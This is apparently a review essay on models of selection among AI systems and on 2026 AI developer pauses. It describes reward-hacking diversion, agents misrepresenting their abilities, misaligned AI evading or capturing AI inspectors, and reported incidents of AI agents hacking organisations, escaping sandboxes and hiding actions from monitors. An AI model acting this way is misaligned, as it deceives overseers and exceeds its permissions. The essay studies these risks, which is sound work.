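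The post also suggests that people could offer machines better contracts instead of just destroying the mutants they detect. This would work only if the machines wanted something a contract could offer, and machines in the model have no wants. The third suggestion, that some mutants might reproduce by taking from other machines rather than from people, is perhaps the most damaging to the model. Ely and Szentes assume that diverted output always comes from people's share. Machines that took hardware from one another would be more like the cheats in a microbe culture, and could reduce the number of machines.

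Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents may soon do people's shopping and will sometimes misjudge what people want. In a large market, independent mistakes in both directions cancel out. But if many agents favour the same marketplace, or if someone manipulates the agents, prices may no longer reflect what people want. Hadfield and Koh think AI in production could make this worse, and cite Ely and Szentes's result as an extreme case.

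In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) considers rules rather than prices. He models a population of farmers, which can stand for AI systems, firms or governments. The farmers plant, trade and expand. Those that send more to people have less to invest in expansion, so selection works against them. Chassang asks whether suitable rules for sharing and trading could protect them.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites a later version of Ely and Szentes's paper, dated December 2025, but his AI agents do not reproduce, and their objectives stay fixed. Each firm gives an agent computing capacity, which the agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem the test was meant to check. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task.

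Prices limit how much capacity the agents in this model divert, even though owners can't control the agents directly. If all agents divert more, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, and because each agent's objective includes profit, it then diverts less.

But Pinter also assumes that diversion increases the risk of a disaster that harms every firm. In the model, this shared danger encourages further diversion. A single agent has almost no effect on the total risk, so it takes the risk as given. The disaster would reduce profits but not test scores, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive. One of Pinter's examples has three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of their capacity. With his numbers, a disaster that destroys 99 per cent of output has a probability of about 14 per cent in the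 best equilibrium and about 99 per cent in the worst.

The numbers in that example are illustrative. To get more plausible ones, Pinter collected twelve sets of estimates from four AI models. The central estimates implied that agents would divert between 1 and 7 per cent of capacity, with no second, worse equilibrium. This is weak evidence because the estimates are the models' guesses, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory.

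Pinter's model also suggests that monitoring may help less than a single firm expects. If one firm pays for better checks, its agent does more useful work. If every firm pays for them, they all want more workers, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which cancels some of the improvement. Firms could still benefit people by moving a little of their spending from computing capacity to checks.

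### An experiment with sellers of arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection among actual AI systems in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Their market had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The agents differed only in their prompts, the written instructions each received before its task.

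The starting prompt told an agent only that it was an assistant for an arithmetic service and should submit a number. The language model rewrote this prompt with variations to create the first 20 agents. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. An agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. There were two versions of the market:

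- In the accuracy market, an agent paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but an agent paid 1 unit for every token it wrote. A token is a word or part of a word.

An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the experimenters picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round, and the language model rewrote that survivor's prompt for a new agent, which started with another 1,000 units.

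The agents had no information about the payments or the threat of bankruptcy. They had no memory, received no feedback and could not communicate, so they could not plan or collude. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the rules of the market either.

Rewriting alone might change the prompts in some consistent direction, so Pilgrim and colleagues included a control without payments. In each round of the control, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each of the three versions ten times, using the same sets of problems for all three. The last column of the table is calculated from their averages and the payment rules.

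| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Average gain or loss per agent, first and last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | −215 → +70 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | −209 → −60 |
| Control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | no payments |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although the market didn't reward wrong answers. The model gets more sums right when it writes out its working. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between the number of tokens and the share of correct answers was 0.82, and it was about as strong in the control. Selection for short answers therefore also produced more wrong ones. The surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

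No run of the token market ended with higher average accuracy than any run of the accuracy market. In eight of the ten token runs, all the agents in the last round descended from a single agent among the original 20, which never happened in the control.

The control strengthens the evidence that selection caused the collapse in the token market. Accuracy seemed to rise in the control without any selection, perhaps because rewritten prompts tend to include instructions to work more carefully, although the increase could have been chance. Selection in the token market overcame any tendency of rewriting to raise accuracy. In the accuracy market, rewriting may account for part of the improvement.

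Hendrycks calls AI systems selfish if they spread without serving people. The silent calculators fit that description, though no agent was pursuing an aim of its own. But the same competition produced careful agents in the accuracy market, where mistakes were heavily penalised. This supports Boudry and Friederich, who doubt that a market, even a ruthless one, will favour selfish traits if the people choosing among AI systems know what they want. The harmful result required a market that rewarded unchecked answers, and Pilgrim and colleagues point out that people can't or don't check the results of some real tasks.

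Agents can also make checking harder. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. This shows how competition might corrupt the signals buyers rely on, although the changes did not come from blind selection, since the agents could reflect on their results.

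### Whether the market itself survives

In the token market, selection hurt the buyers and helped the sellers. Counting the wrong answers they also bought, buyers paid about 270 units per correct answer in the first round and about 1,000 in the last. The average agent's loss fell from 209 to 60 units a round. The agents as a group still depended on outside money, which came from the 1,000 units each replacement brought. That dependence resulted more from the prices the experimenters chose than from selection, which was moving the agents towards profit.

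The market could not have destroyed itself, because the experimenters guaranteed 100 units for any answer. Real buyers could leave. Suppose they can't tell a careful agent from a careless one, and they all leave once fewer than 20 per cent of answers are correct. Careful agents have higher costs but no extra customers, so careless ones replace them until the buyers leave and every agent goes bankrupt. This would be evolutionary suicide among the sellers. If buyers can check the answers, they will move to the careful agents, and the market will become more like the accuracy market. So transparency matters here too, and could protect sellers as well as buyers.

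Ely and Szentes's stable equilibrium looks more like evolutionary murder than evolutionary suicide. In the example, the numbers of machines and firms both triple, while people's consumption falls to zero. The consumers own the firms, but they gain nothing from the extra ones because no firm makes a profit. Machines and electricity are so plentiful relative to their use that both have a price of zero.

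An owner would therefore lose nothing by unplugging a machine, but this would not help people, because the other machines would use its electricity to make more copies. If all the owners unplugged their machines together, production would stop, since the model contains no other way to make anything. A real economy would probably have alternatives, such as older equipment, human labour or new software, and the outcome would depend on whether people had kept them.

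Both studies leave out most of what could speed up or slow down selection in a whole economy. Ely and Szentes's economy has no wages, laws or programmers, and its machines all make the same product. The experiment used one language model for one task, in a market where the agents did not trade. Neither study can show how strong selection among commercial AI systems is compared with the deliberate choices of the companies that design them.

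They also start from a point at which firms or customers already depend on AI. The AI systems' behaviour evolves while the willingness to delegate to them stays fixed, so neither study tests whether competition would push a cautious firm to delegate. Pinter's model has the same limitation, because its firms can't produce anything without AI. He notes that letting them produce without it would make it possible to study whether they adopt AI at all.

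## Models of delegation and of humans and AI as interacting populations

Pinter's model leaves out the choice of whether to delegate at all, which other researchers have studied using games. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments on the collective-risk dilemma, in which each member of a group can pay into a common fund and everyone may lose what they kept if the fund misses its target. Groups succeeded more often when members chose or programmed an artificial agent to play for them. The agent seems to act as a commitment, because its owner can't abandon the plan out of annoyance at what others have just done.

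Delegation also had drawbacks. In the collective-risk games, the members' gains were very unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. In other experiments, people cooperated less with machines than with other people and cheated more through an agent than in person. In an evolutionary model that Han and colleagues cite, people became less cooperative when the machines around them were cooperative enough to exploit.

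So delegation does not always harm a group. But in the collective-risk games, each agent followed a plan its owner had chosen. The danger is different when people accept an AI system's work without knowing whether it is right.

### When nobody checks the work

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes five ways of using AI. A person can challenge its answers and rebuild the reasoning, take turns with it to develop ideas, audit its work before using it, check only important tasks, or accept nearly everything. People move between these habits as their trust changes, they notice errors, or they tire of checking. Those who mainly want more output tend to end up accepting nearly everything, because fluent answers hide errors that only checking would reveal.

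Hila then reduces the choice to two options, responsible use and unchecked delegation, and ranks the payoffs without giving them numbers. For illustration, suppose two colleagues build on each other's AI-written reports. Checking a report takes its author 2 hours and saves the other colleague 3 hours of correcting errors. If each starts with 10 free hours, they end up with:

| | Second colleague checks | Second colleague delegates unchecked |
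|---|---|---|
| First colleague checks | 11 and 11 | 8 and 13 |
| First colleague delegates unchecked | 13 and 8 | 10 and 10 |

Each colleague saves 2 hours by not checking, whatever the other does. So both stop checking, and each ends up with 10 hours instead of 11. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

The result depends on who suffers from the errors. If an unchecked report also wasted 3 hours of its own author's time, checking would save the author more time than it took, and the dilemma would disappear. Hila assumes that the payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma and offers no measurements to show that they are.

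The second part of the model is an equation for the payoff from unchecked delegation when n people do it:

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn.

P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is the added benefit when one more person works the same way. Beyond some number of users, quality falls because errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the work.

The equation doesn't cover people who check, so this example uses a second, invented formula for them. Suppose there are 100 people, and each gains 0.02 for every person who works the same way. Apart from this gain, checking gives a payoff of 6. Unchecked delegation gives 10 until half the people have adopted it, and then 0.1 less for each additional person who does.

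| People who delegate unchecked | Payoff from delegating | Payoff from checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| 75 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

If everyone went back to checking, each person would get 8 and be better off. But someone who went back alone would get only 6. Hila calls this sociotechnical lock-in, a shared habit that now leaves people worse off but that no one gains by dropping alone.

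A steeper decline in quality would weaken the lock-in. If quality fell by 0.16 for each further person, an individual would no longer gain by delegating once about 83 people did it, and the other 17 would continue to check. Similarly, the advantage of height can disappear as a field of plants thins.

In the model, users therefore gain individually and share the damage, but there is no threshold beyond which they can't persist, so it is closer to the overgrazed pasture than to evolutionary suicide. Hila mentions that lock-in may break down if errors multiply and nobody can tell good products from bad, but the equation doesn't show whether people would then recover or fail. They could recover only if someone still knew how to check. If experienced checkers had to train new ones, too few might be left to do so, and the model would then have a point of no return.

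Hila also thinks a minority of careful users could persist, and that discussion in small groups or institutional rules could protect good standards. In the game with two colleagues, a penalty worth more than 2 hours for each unchecked report would be enough, provided somebody could detect such reports.

### AI that depends on people for repairs

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) let the AI systems evolve as well. Their AI population consists of instances, each a fixed amount of computing power running a copy of a model. Instances with the same inherited behaviour form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting a few months to a year.

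In each generation, an instance either provides a service to people or uses all its resources to make more instances. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour aligned and the second self-directed, whatever the system's aims may be. From time to time, a failure hits every instance in a lineage at once, for example because they share faulty software. People then repair some of them, and try to choose the aligned ones. The average number of instances that each one leaves is:

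| | After a shared failure | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | s h_H + h_A | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s) h_H + h_A | m |

- m is the number of new instances that a self-directed instance produces in a normal generation, and c is the fraction lost by serving people.
- h_H is the number of instances that human repair adds, and h_A is the number that the AI lineage can restore by itself.
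- s is the accuracy of the repairers. At 1 they repair only aligned instances, and at one half they choose blindly.

A healthier or richer human population can support every AI lineage, including those that did nothing for people, so this general benefit doesn't favour alignment. Repair can favour alignment because instances that served people get more of the help.

Alignment then works like insurance. Suppose people repair only aligned instances and AI can't repair itself. The first failure wipes out a lineage whose instances are all self-directed. If c is 0.1, a lineage with a fifth of its instances aligned grows 2 per cent less in normal generations, but it survives. Over many generations, selection favours the lineage with the best balance between growth and protection.

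If p is the chance of a failure in each generation, the favoured share of aligned behaviour is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives more than one. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, it gives:

| Accuracy of repair | AI's capacity for repair, relative to people's | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
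| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0 |

Alignment therefore disappears long before AI can repair itself as well as people can. It also disappears if people often repair the wrong instances, even if AI depends heavily on people.

### How selection removes the need for people

Selection can weaken this dependence. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage can put some of its resources into repairing itself. Suppose a unit of resources spent on serving people brings 9 units of human repair after a failure. If the same unit spent on self-repair yields 8 units, selection still favours service, but if it yields 10, selection favours lineages that provide no service. In an example with failures in 5 per cent of generations, the aligned share drops from about 45 per cent to zero as soon as self-repair yields more repair than service does.

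Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair, doubling the number of AI instances halves the help each one gets, while each instance's ability to repair itself stays the same. If the AI population can keep growing without human help, alignment eventually disappears permanently. If it can't, its size is limited, and alignment may return after failures have reduced the population.

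In the model, people's behaviour can also evolve, because they inherit the habit of evaluating AI. Evaluation takes effort, so if everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, those who don't evaluate it leave slightly more descendants. Evaluators become rarer, repair becomes less accurate, and selection stops favouring alignment. If evaluators get enough extra benefit, the habit can spread, but only if enough people already have it.

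Directly controlling which AI systems multiply also has limits. Suppose service reduces an AI instance's growth by 10 per cent, a convincing pretence of service reduces it by 15 per cent, and evaluators are wrong 10 per cent of the time. A 30 per cent penalty for apparent self-direction favours genuine service, but a 90 per cent penalty favours pretence, because honest instances lose too much when evaluators wrongly penalise them. Alignment can also fade once control ends. If people then help all instances equally and service slows growth by 5 per cent a generation, the ratio of a fully aligned lineage to self-directed ones falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value after 50 generations.

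### Human decline and the brake on it

Alignment may persist and still be too weak to protect people. Lo and Zhao write human population growth as

g + E[fb − (1 − f)d],

where g is the growth rate without AI, b is the benefit of aligned activity and d is the harm of self-directed activity. E is people's exposure to AI, which increases as AI becomes more abundant relative to people.

Suppose g is 0.2, b and d are both 1, and E can't exceed 1. The human population then keeps growing at full exposure only if the aligned share is above 40 per cent. If the aligned share is 20 per cent, the human growth rate is +0.14 when E is 0.1 but falls to −0.4 when E reaches 1, a loss of about a third in each human generation. If AI can grow faster than the human population without human repairs, exposure keeps rising and the human population shrinks towards zero. The model assumes that self-directed AI harms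 people and doesn't derive that harm from wages, food supplies or violence.

This decline stops short of zero if AI depends completely on people for repairs. As people become scarce, each failure destroys more of the AI population. The remaining people can then recover because fewer AI systems are harming them. In one simulation, the AI population collapsed, people recovered, and AI began to grow again. This resembles the case in Vitale and Kisdi's model where predators have no other food and become scarce along with their prey.

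The guarantee is weak because Lo and Zhao prove only that human numbers don't dwindle to zero. The numbers could still become very low, and the model leaves out the chance events that can wipe out a small population.

Even a limited ability to repair itself can free AI from the brake. Lo and Zhao simulated a race in which more people meant more repair and so more alignment, while more AI meant more exposure to harm. Every run started from the same state, and only the timing of the failures varied. People won the race within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs. In one run that people won, five failures in the first human generation held AI back until alignment was high enough, whereas in one that they lost, there was only one failure in that generation.

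### Whose extinction it is

The model describes evolutionary murder when AI keeps growing while people disappear. The result about people who don't evaluate AI is closer to evolutionary suicide, because skipping the evaluation helps the individual but, as it spreads, damages something everyone relies on. The model also has a threshold, which in the example is an aligned share of 40 per cent. Human numbers rise without limit above it and eventually fall to zero below it. But this extinction also requires AI that can outgrow people without their help, so people's habits alone can't cause it.

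It also makes the questionable assumption that evaluating AI is an inherited habit. A government can instead tax everyone and pay inspectors to do the evaluating. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change the outcome.

The AI population could destroy itself in a version of the model where people can't repair anything once their numbers fall below some level. Self-directed instances would outgrow aligned ones and reduce the human population below that level, and the next failure would eliminate AI. If failures occur in 2 per cent of AI generations and there are 50 AI generations to each human one, the chance of such a failure within one human generation is at least 64 per cent. The surviving people could then multiply again.

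Another weakness of most of these predictions is that they assume AI behaviour reaches its favoured level at once. When Lo and Zhao simulated how alignment changes after human control ends, it typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to that level. At 25 years a generation, even the fastest case takes 300 years, which leaves plenty of time to change the rules or the AI systems.

### What people receive as AI needs them less

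Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people partly because those institutions depended on people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models a similar idea as a bargain between people and AI. People receive a share x of all resources, and AI uses the rest. Each side's preferences in the model represent only what that side reliably does.

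If people receive enough to keep their labour and institutions going, AI produces

κ(1 − x),

where κ is its capability. If they receive less, it produces only a fraction θ of that amount. This fraction is AI's independence from people. At θ = 0.7, AI with all the resources but no human help produces 70 per cent of what it could produce with help.

An AI population that places no value on people's welfare compares κ(1 − x) with κθ, and therefore gives people a share of at most 1 − θ. Capability (κ) cancels, so it affects this limit only if more capable AI is also more independent.

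Mohseni sets people's payoff at 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources they hold and s is how much they can get out of them. Before AI, people held everything and s was 1, so their payoff was 0.63. Suppose AI raises s to 5, so people need only 20 per cent of the resources to be as well off as before. Suppose also that 5 per cent is enough to keep human labour going, and that people would get 0.13 if bargaining broke down.

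| AI's independence (θ) | Largest share AI would give | People's payoff at that share | People's payoff if AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | none | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Once independence passes 0.8 in this example, no bargain that AI would accept leaves people as well off as before. If AI has strong bargaining power, it can make people worse off at much lower levels of independence, because it has to give them only enough to keep them working.

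Competition among AI systems helps people, but only up to the limit in the second column. If two systems both need human help, they bid against each other until the winning bid equals the value of the help, which falls to zero as θ approaches 1. Systems that run copies of one model, or belong to one developer, may not bid against each other.

Competition among people has the opposite effect. If several identical groups can supply what AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have if bargaining failed. A group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the supply of advanced chips, can do well for much longer. Mohseni points out that everyone else then depends on how that group treats them.

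People could also keep some influence by being able to damage AI if bargaining fails. This works only if the damage is large relative to what AI can produce, so the threat weakens if AI's output grows faster than people's ability to disrupt it.

After that, people remain as well off as before only if AI gives their welfare enough weight compared with its own goal. In the example, that weight must be at least 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1 when κ is 10, and at least 0.97 when κ is 100. The exact numbers depend on the units, but the required weight rises because a more capable system loses more output for each unit of resources it leaves to people. If people's own productivity rises as fast as AI's capability, the required weight stays the same. Mohseni's conclusion that alignment must become nearly perfect therefore holds only if AI's demand for resources keeps rising faster than people's need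 for them falls.

An independent AI population might also leave people alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then keep what they had, but thinks this is unlikely if AI can outbid them for land, energy and materials. In biology, partners that become unnecessary do not always survive. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, the part that powers most complex cells, after it acquired another way to do an essential job. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell sharply once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them.

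Alignment must also survive competition among AI variants. Suppose an aligned variant leaves people 20 per cent of its resources, while a misaligned one keeps everything. Inspectors catch 80 per cent of misaligned systems and take half their resources. Misaligned systems then lose 40 per cent on average, more than aligned systems give up, so they die out. But if the inspectors are AI systems from the same population, fewer of them are reliable as misalignment spreads. Once misaligned systems make up half the population, their average loss falls to 20 per cent, the same as for aligned systems, and if they spread any further they take over.

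This boundary is abrupt, but selection doesn't carry the population across it, because misaligned systems become rarer below it. Something else has to push the population across, such as the release of many faulty systems at once. But if better concealment reduced the inspectors' initial success rate below 40 per cent, misaligned systems could spread even from very small numbers.

In Mohseni's model, AI gains what people lose, so the model describes one population harming another. It doesn't track that harm as far as extinction, because its main threshold is the point at which people become worse off than they were before AI. Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent as its capability grows, but the model doesn't explain why. Lo and Zhao offer one possible reason, which is that AI lineages that repair themselves may outgrow those that rely on people. A firm that wants fewer staff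 could also make AI more independent deliberately, but neither model includes firms that choose how much to delegate.

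## AI developers, their customers and states in 2026

In 2026, firms had to decide in public how far to go with AI. If delegating to AI benefits each competitor, as the comparison with the field of tall plants requires, those that hold back should lose ground. The year's events allow a rough test of this for AI developers, their customers and states.

### What the developers stopped, and for how long

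Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged in its safety policy to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor (2026) reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One would expect such a change if a developer loses its position by holding back.

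Then a series of accidents began. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced on 21 July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, an AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these incidents and similar ones at Meta and Google.

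OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in the following months. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the August pauses listed in this table.

| Month | Developer | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run |
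| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with a later model, GPT-6.2, on sale by November |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least until January |

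OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some of them escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training.

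OpenAI made that decision itself. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other flaws in its internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

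Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the company's delay in November and that it wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment, while its current models stay on sale. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei called the delays "costly" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but the company is still doing smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time.

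Anthropic also limited one kind of delegation by deciding to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports a November METR study finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. At that rate, a developer without such help would need almost a year to match six months of a rival's progress. This is the clearest sign from 2026 that delegation benefits a competitor, although it comes from one study of one company.

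Anthropic gives up little of this advantage by waiting 14 days. If a new model arrived every six months, the wait would cover about 8 per cent of the time, and Anthropic could presumably use the previous model meanwhile. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, which would cover between a third and a half of the time. UNN attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and rivals, and Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen it.

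### Did holding back cost them anything?

Anthropic's revenue figures come from its filing for a stock market listing, as reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). OpenAI is not listed, and most of its figures come from anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites a single anonymous source for its third-quarter revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives its annualised revenue, which is the current pace of sales extended over a full year. The operating loss figure comes from press reports relayed by the Israeli news site ynet in *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026).

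| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss, July to September | $0.6 billion | about $13.5 billion |
| Annualised revenue, end of September | $71 billion | about $50 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | about $50 billion (end of November) |

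The two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past, so the growth rates are easier to compare than the amounts.

An earlier Axios report, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), conflicts with the table. Also relying on unnamed sources, it put the figure at close to $70 billion in late September. The table's figure of $50 billion fits the other evidence better. OpenAI has said on the record that its annualised revenue grew by more than 70 per cent in the third quarter. If it rose steadily from $29 billion to $50 billion, it averaged about $40 billion a year, or $10 billion for the quarter, which matches the reported revenue. The same percentage growth ending at $70 billion would have brought in about $14 billion for the quarter.

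Both companies grew by about 50 per cent in the quarter that contained most of their pauses. Anthropic had grown by more than 140 per cent in the quarter before, but the pauses are unlikely to have caused the slowdown. A pause in training leaves existing products on the market, so it can reduce sales only once the delayed model would have been ready.

Customers did not obviously leave either. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to 30 September, up from more than 950 a year earlier. Because the count covers 12 months of spending, it would barely reflect departures in August or September.

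OpenAI's flat sales in October and November are a better candidate for revenue lost through restraint. They came after the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and left it nearly 20 per cent below its own projections for the quarter. *营收增长失速！OpenAI 11月年化收入500亿美元 比预期少20%* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, traces the story to a *Wall Street Journal* report of 3 December. Customers may have gone elsewhere because OpenAI withheld a stronger model. But the report attributes the shortfall mainly to a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2, which OpenAI did release, and Anthropic, which had also held back some of its work, added $10 billion to its annualised revenue in October alone.

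Investors backed Anthropic despite Amodei's call in September for an industry slowdown. In November the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, at a price above its target range. Amodei announced the training delay 11 days after the offering, so the sale does not show how investors viewed the delay. The shares had already fallen below the offer price in the week before the announcement. Meanwhile, OpenAI cut the amount it was seeking from $30 billion to $20 billion and was struggling to raise even that. One investor told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing.

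There is less evidence about staff. The reports of Anthropic's delay describe staff moving to other work within the company, not leaving for faster rivals. These moves slow its work on more powerful models, but the company can move the staff back.

None of this is a clean test of whether developers that hold back lose customers to one that doesn't, because the two companies held back during the same months. A clean test would need a developer of similar strength that had carried on at full speed.

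### Two readings of the pauses

The pauses can be read as evidence that firms can stop. OpenAI halted its most important training and withheld a model it had planned to sell. Anthropic postponed its next model although nothing had just gone wrong. Neither company suffered a loss that anyone can confidently trace to its restraint. On this reading, competition pushes developers towards risk, but they can still resist, at least for a few weeks.

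The same events also fit a less reassuring account, in which firms stop only after harm that they can survive. OpenAI's August and September pauses each followed an incident. OpenAI lost a few weeks of training, but outsiders suffered much of the harm, and the company has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Learning from accidents would not help if the first one were beyond repair.

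OpenAI's record fits this second account better. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, since OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns before the model went on sale. Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence for the first account, but it did not test that account hard, because the company had just raised a record sum and had seen four months of accidents across the industry. Amodei also rules out a general halt for now, calling it "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

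A long pause by one developer alone would be a much harder test. A rival has little chance to release something better and win over customers in 11 days, but in a year it could do so more than once, especially if AI keeps speeding up its research. The events of 2026 do not show how a developer would behave in that position.

The heads of both companies seem to doubt that voluntary restraint would last. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned on 18 November that the race could encourage excessive risk-taking, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026). Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that most companies comply. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes his proposals, which include mandatory testing and a regulator that could block dangerous releases. Hours after he published them, Altman and OpenAI's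 president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities. Their views deserve some weight because they know the pressures firsthand, but large companies can also gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

### Whether delegation pays for customers

Most firms that might delegate decisions to AI are customers of AI developers. McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit, where any advantage from delegation might be expected to appear, was flat at 37 per cent.

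This is weaker evidence against the claim that delegation wins than it seems. Suppose every insurer has costs of 95 and charges 100, making a profit of 5. AI reduces costs to 85, and competition then forces the price down to 90. Every insurer that uses AI still makes 5, so its managers may report no effect on profit. An insurer that kept its old costs would now lose 5. Similarly, a plant in a field of tall neighbours gets no extra light from its height but would be shaded if it were short.

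Profits would also be flat if AI did not help at all and firms were adopting it because their rivals had, or if the gains took longer than a year to arrive. One could separate these explanations by comparing firms in the same industry that did and did not delegate, and following both for several years. A survey of how many firms report an effect cannot separate them, and it does not measure how large the effects were.

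Research on software comes closer to measuring output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). At the top of that range, a team that used to make 100 code changes for every ten releases would now make 280 for 13, more than twice as many per release. If total downloads stayed the same, each release would get 23 per cent fewer on average.

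Part of the gap may come from work that still needs people, such as deciding what to build and checking that it runs safely. If checking is the bottleneck, a firm could turn more of its extra code into products by checking less, and the modest gains so far would be a reason to expect more pressure to delegate. If demand for software is the limit, dropping the checks would gain the industry little, though one firm might still do it to release a product before its rivals. The figures on releases and downloads are compatible with both explanations.

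Businesses across the economy have adopted AI gradually. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's business survey rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years to reach half. The survey counts any use of AI, even by firms whose staff check everything it produces, so the share that has handed over decisions must be smaller. Nearly four fifths of firms were still operating without AI, which suggests that firms in most industries can still survive without it.

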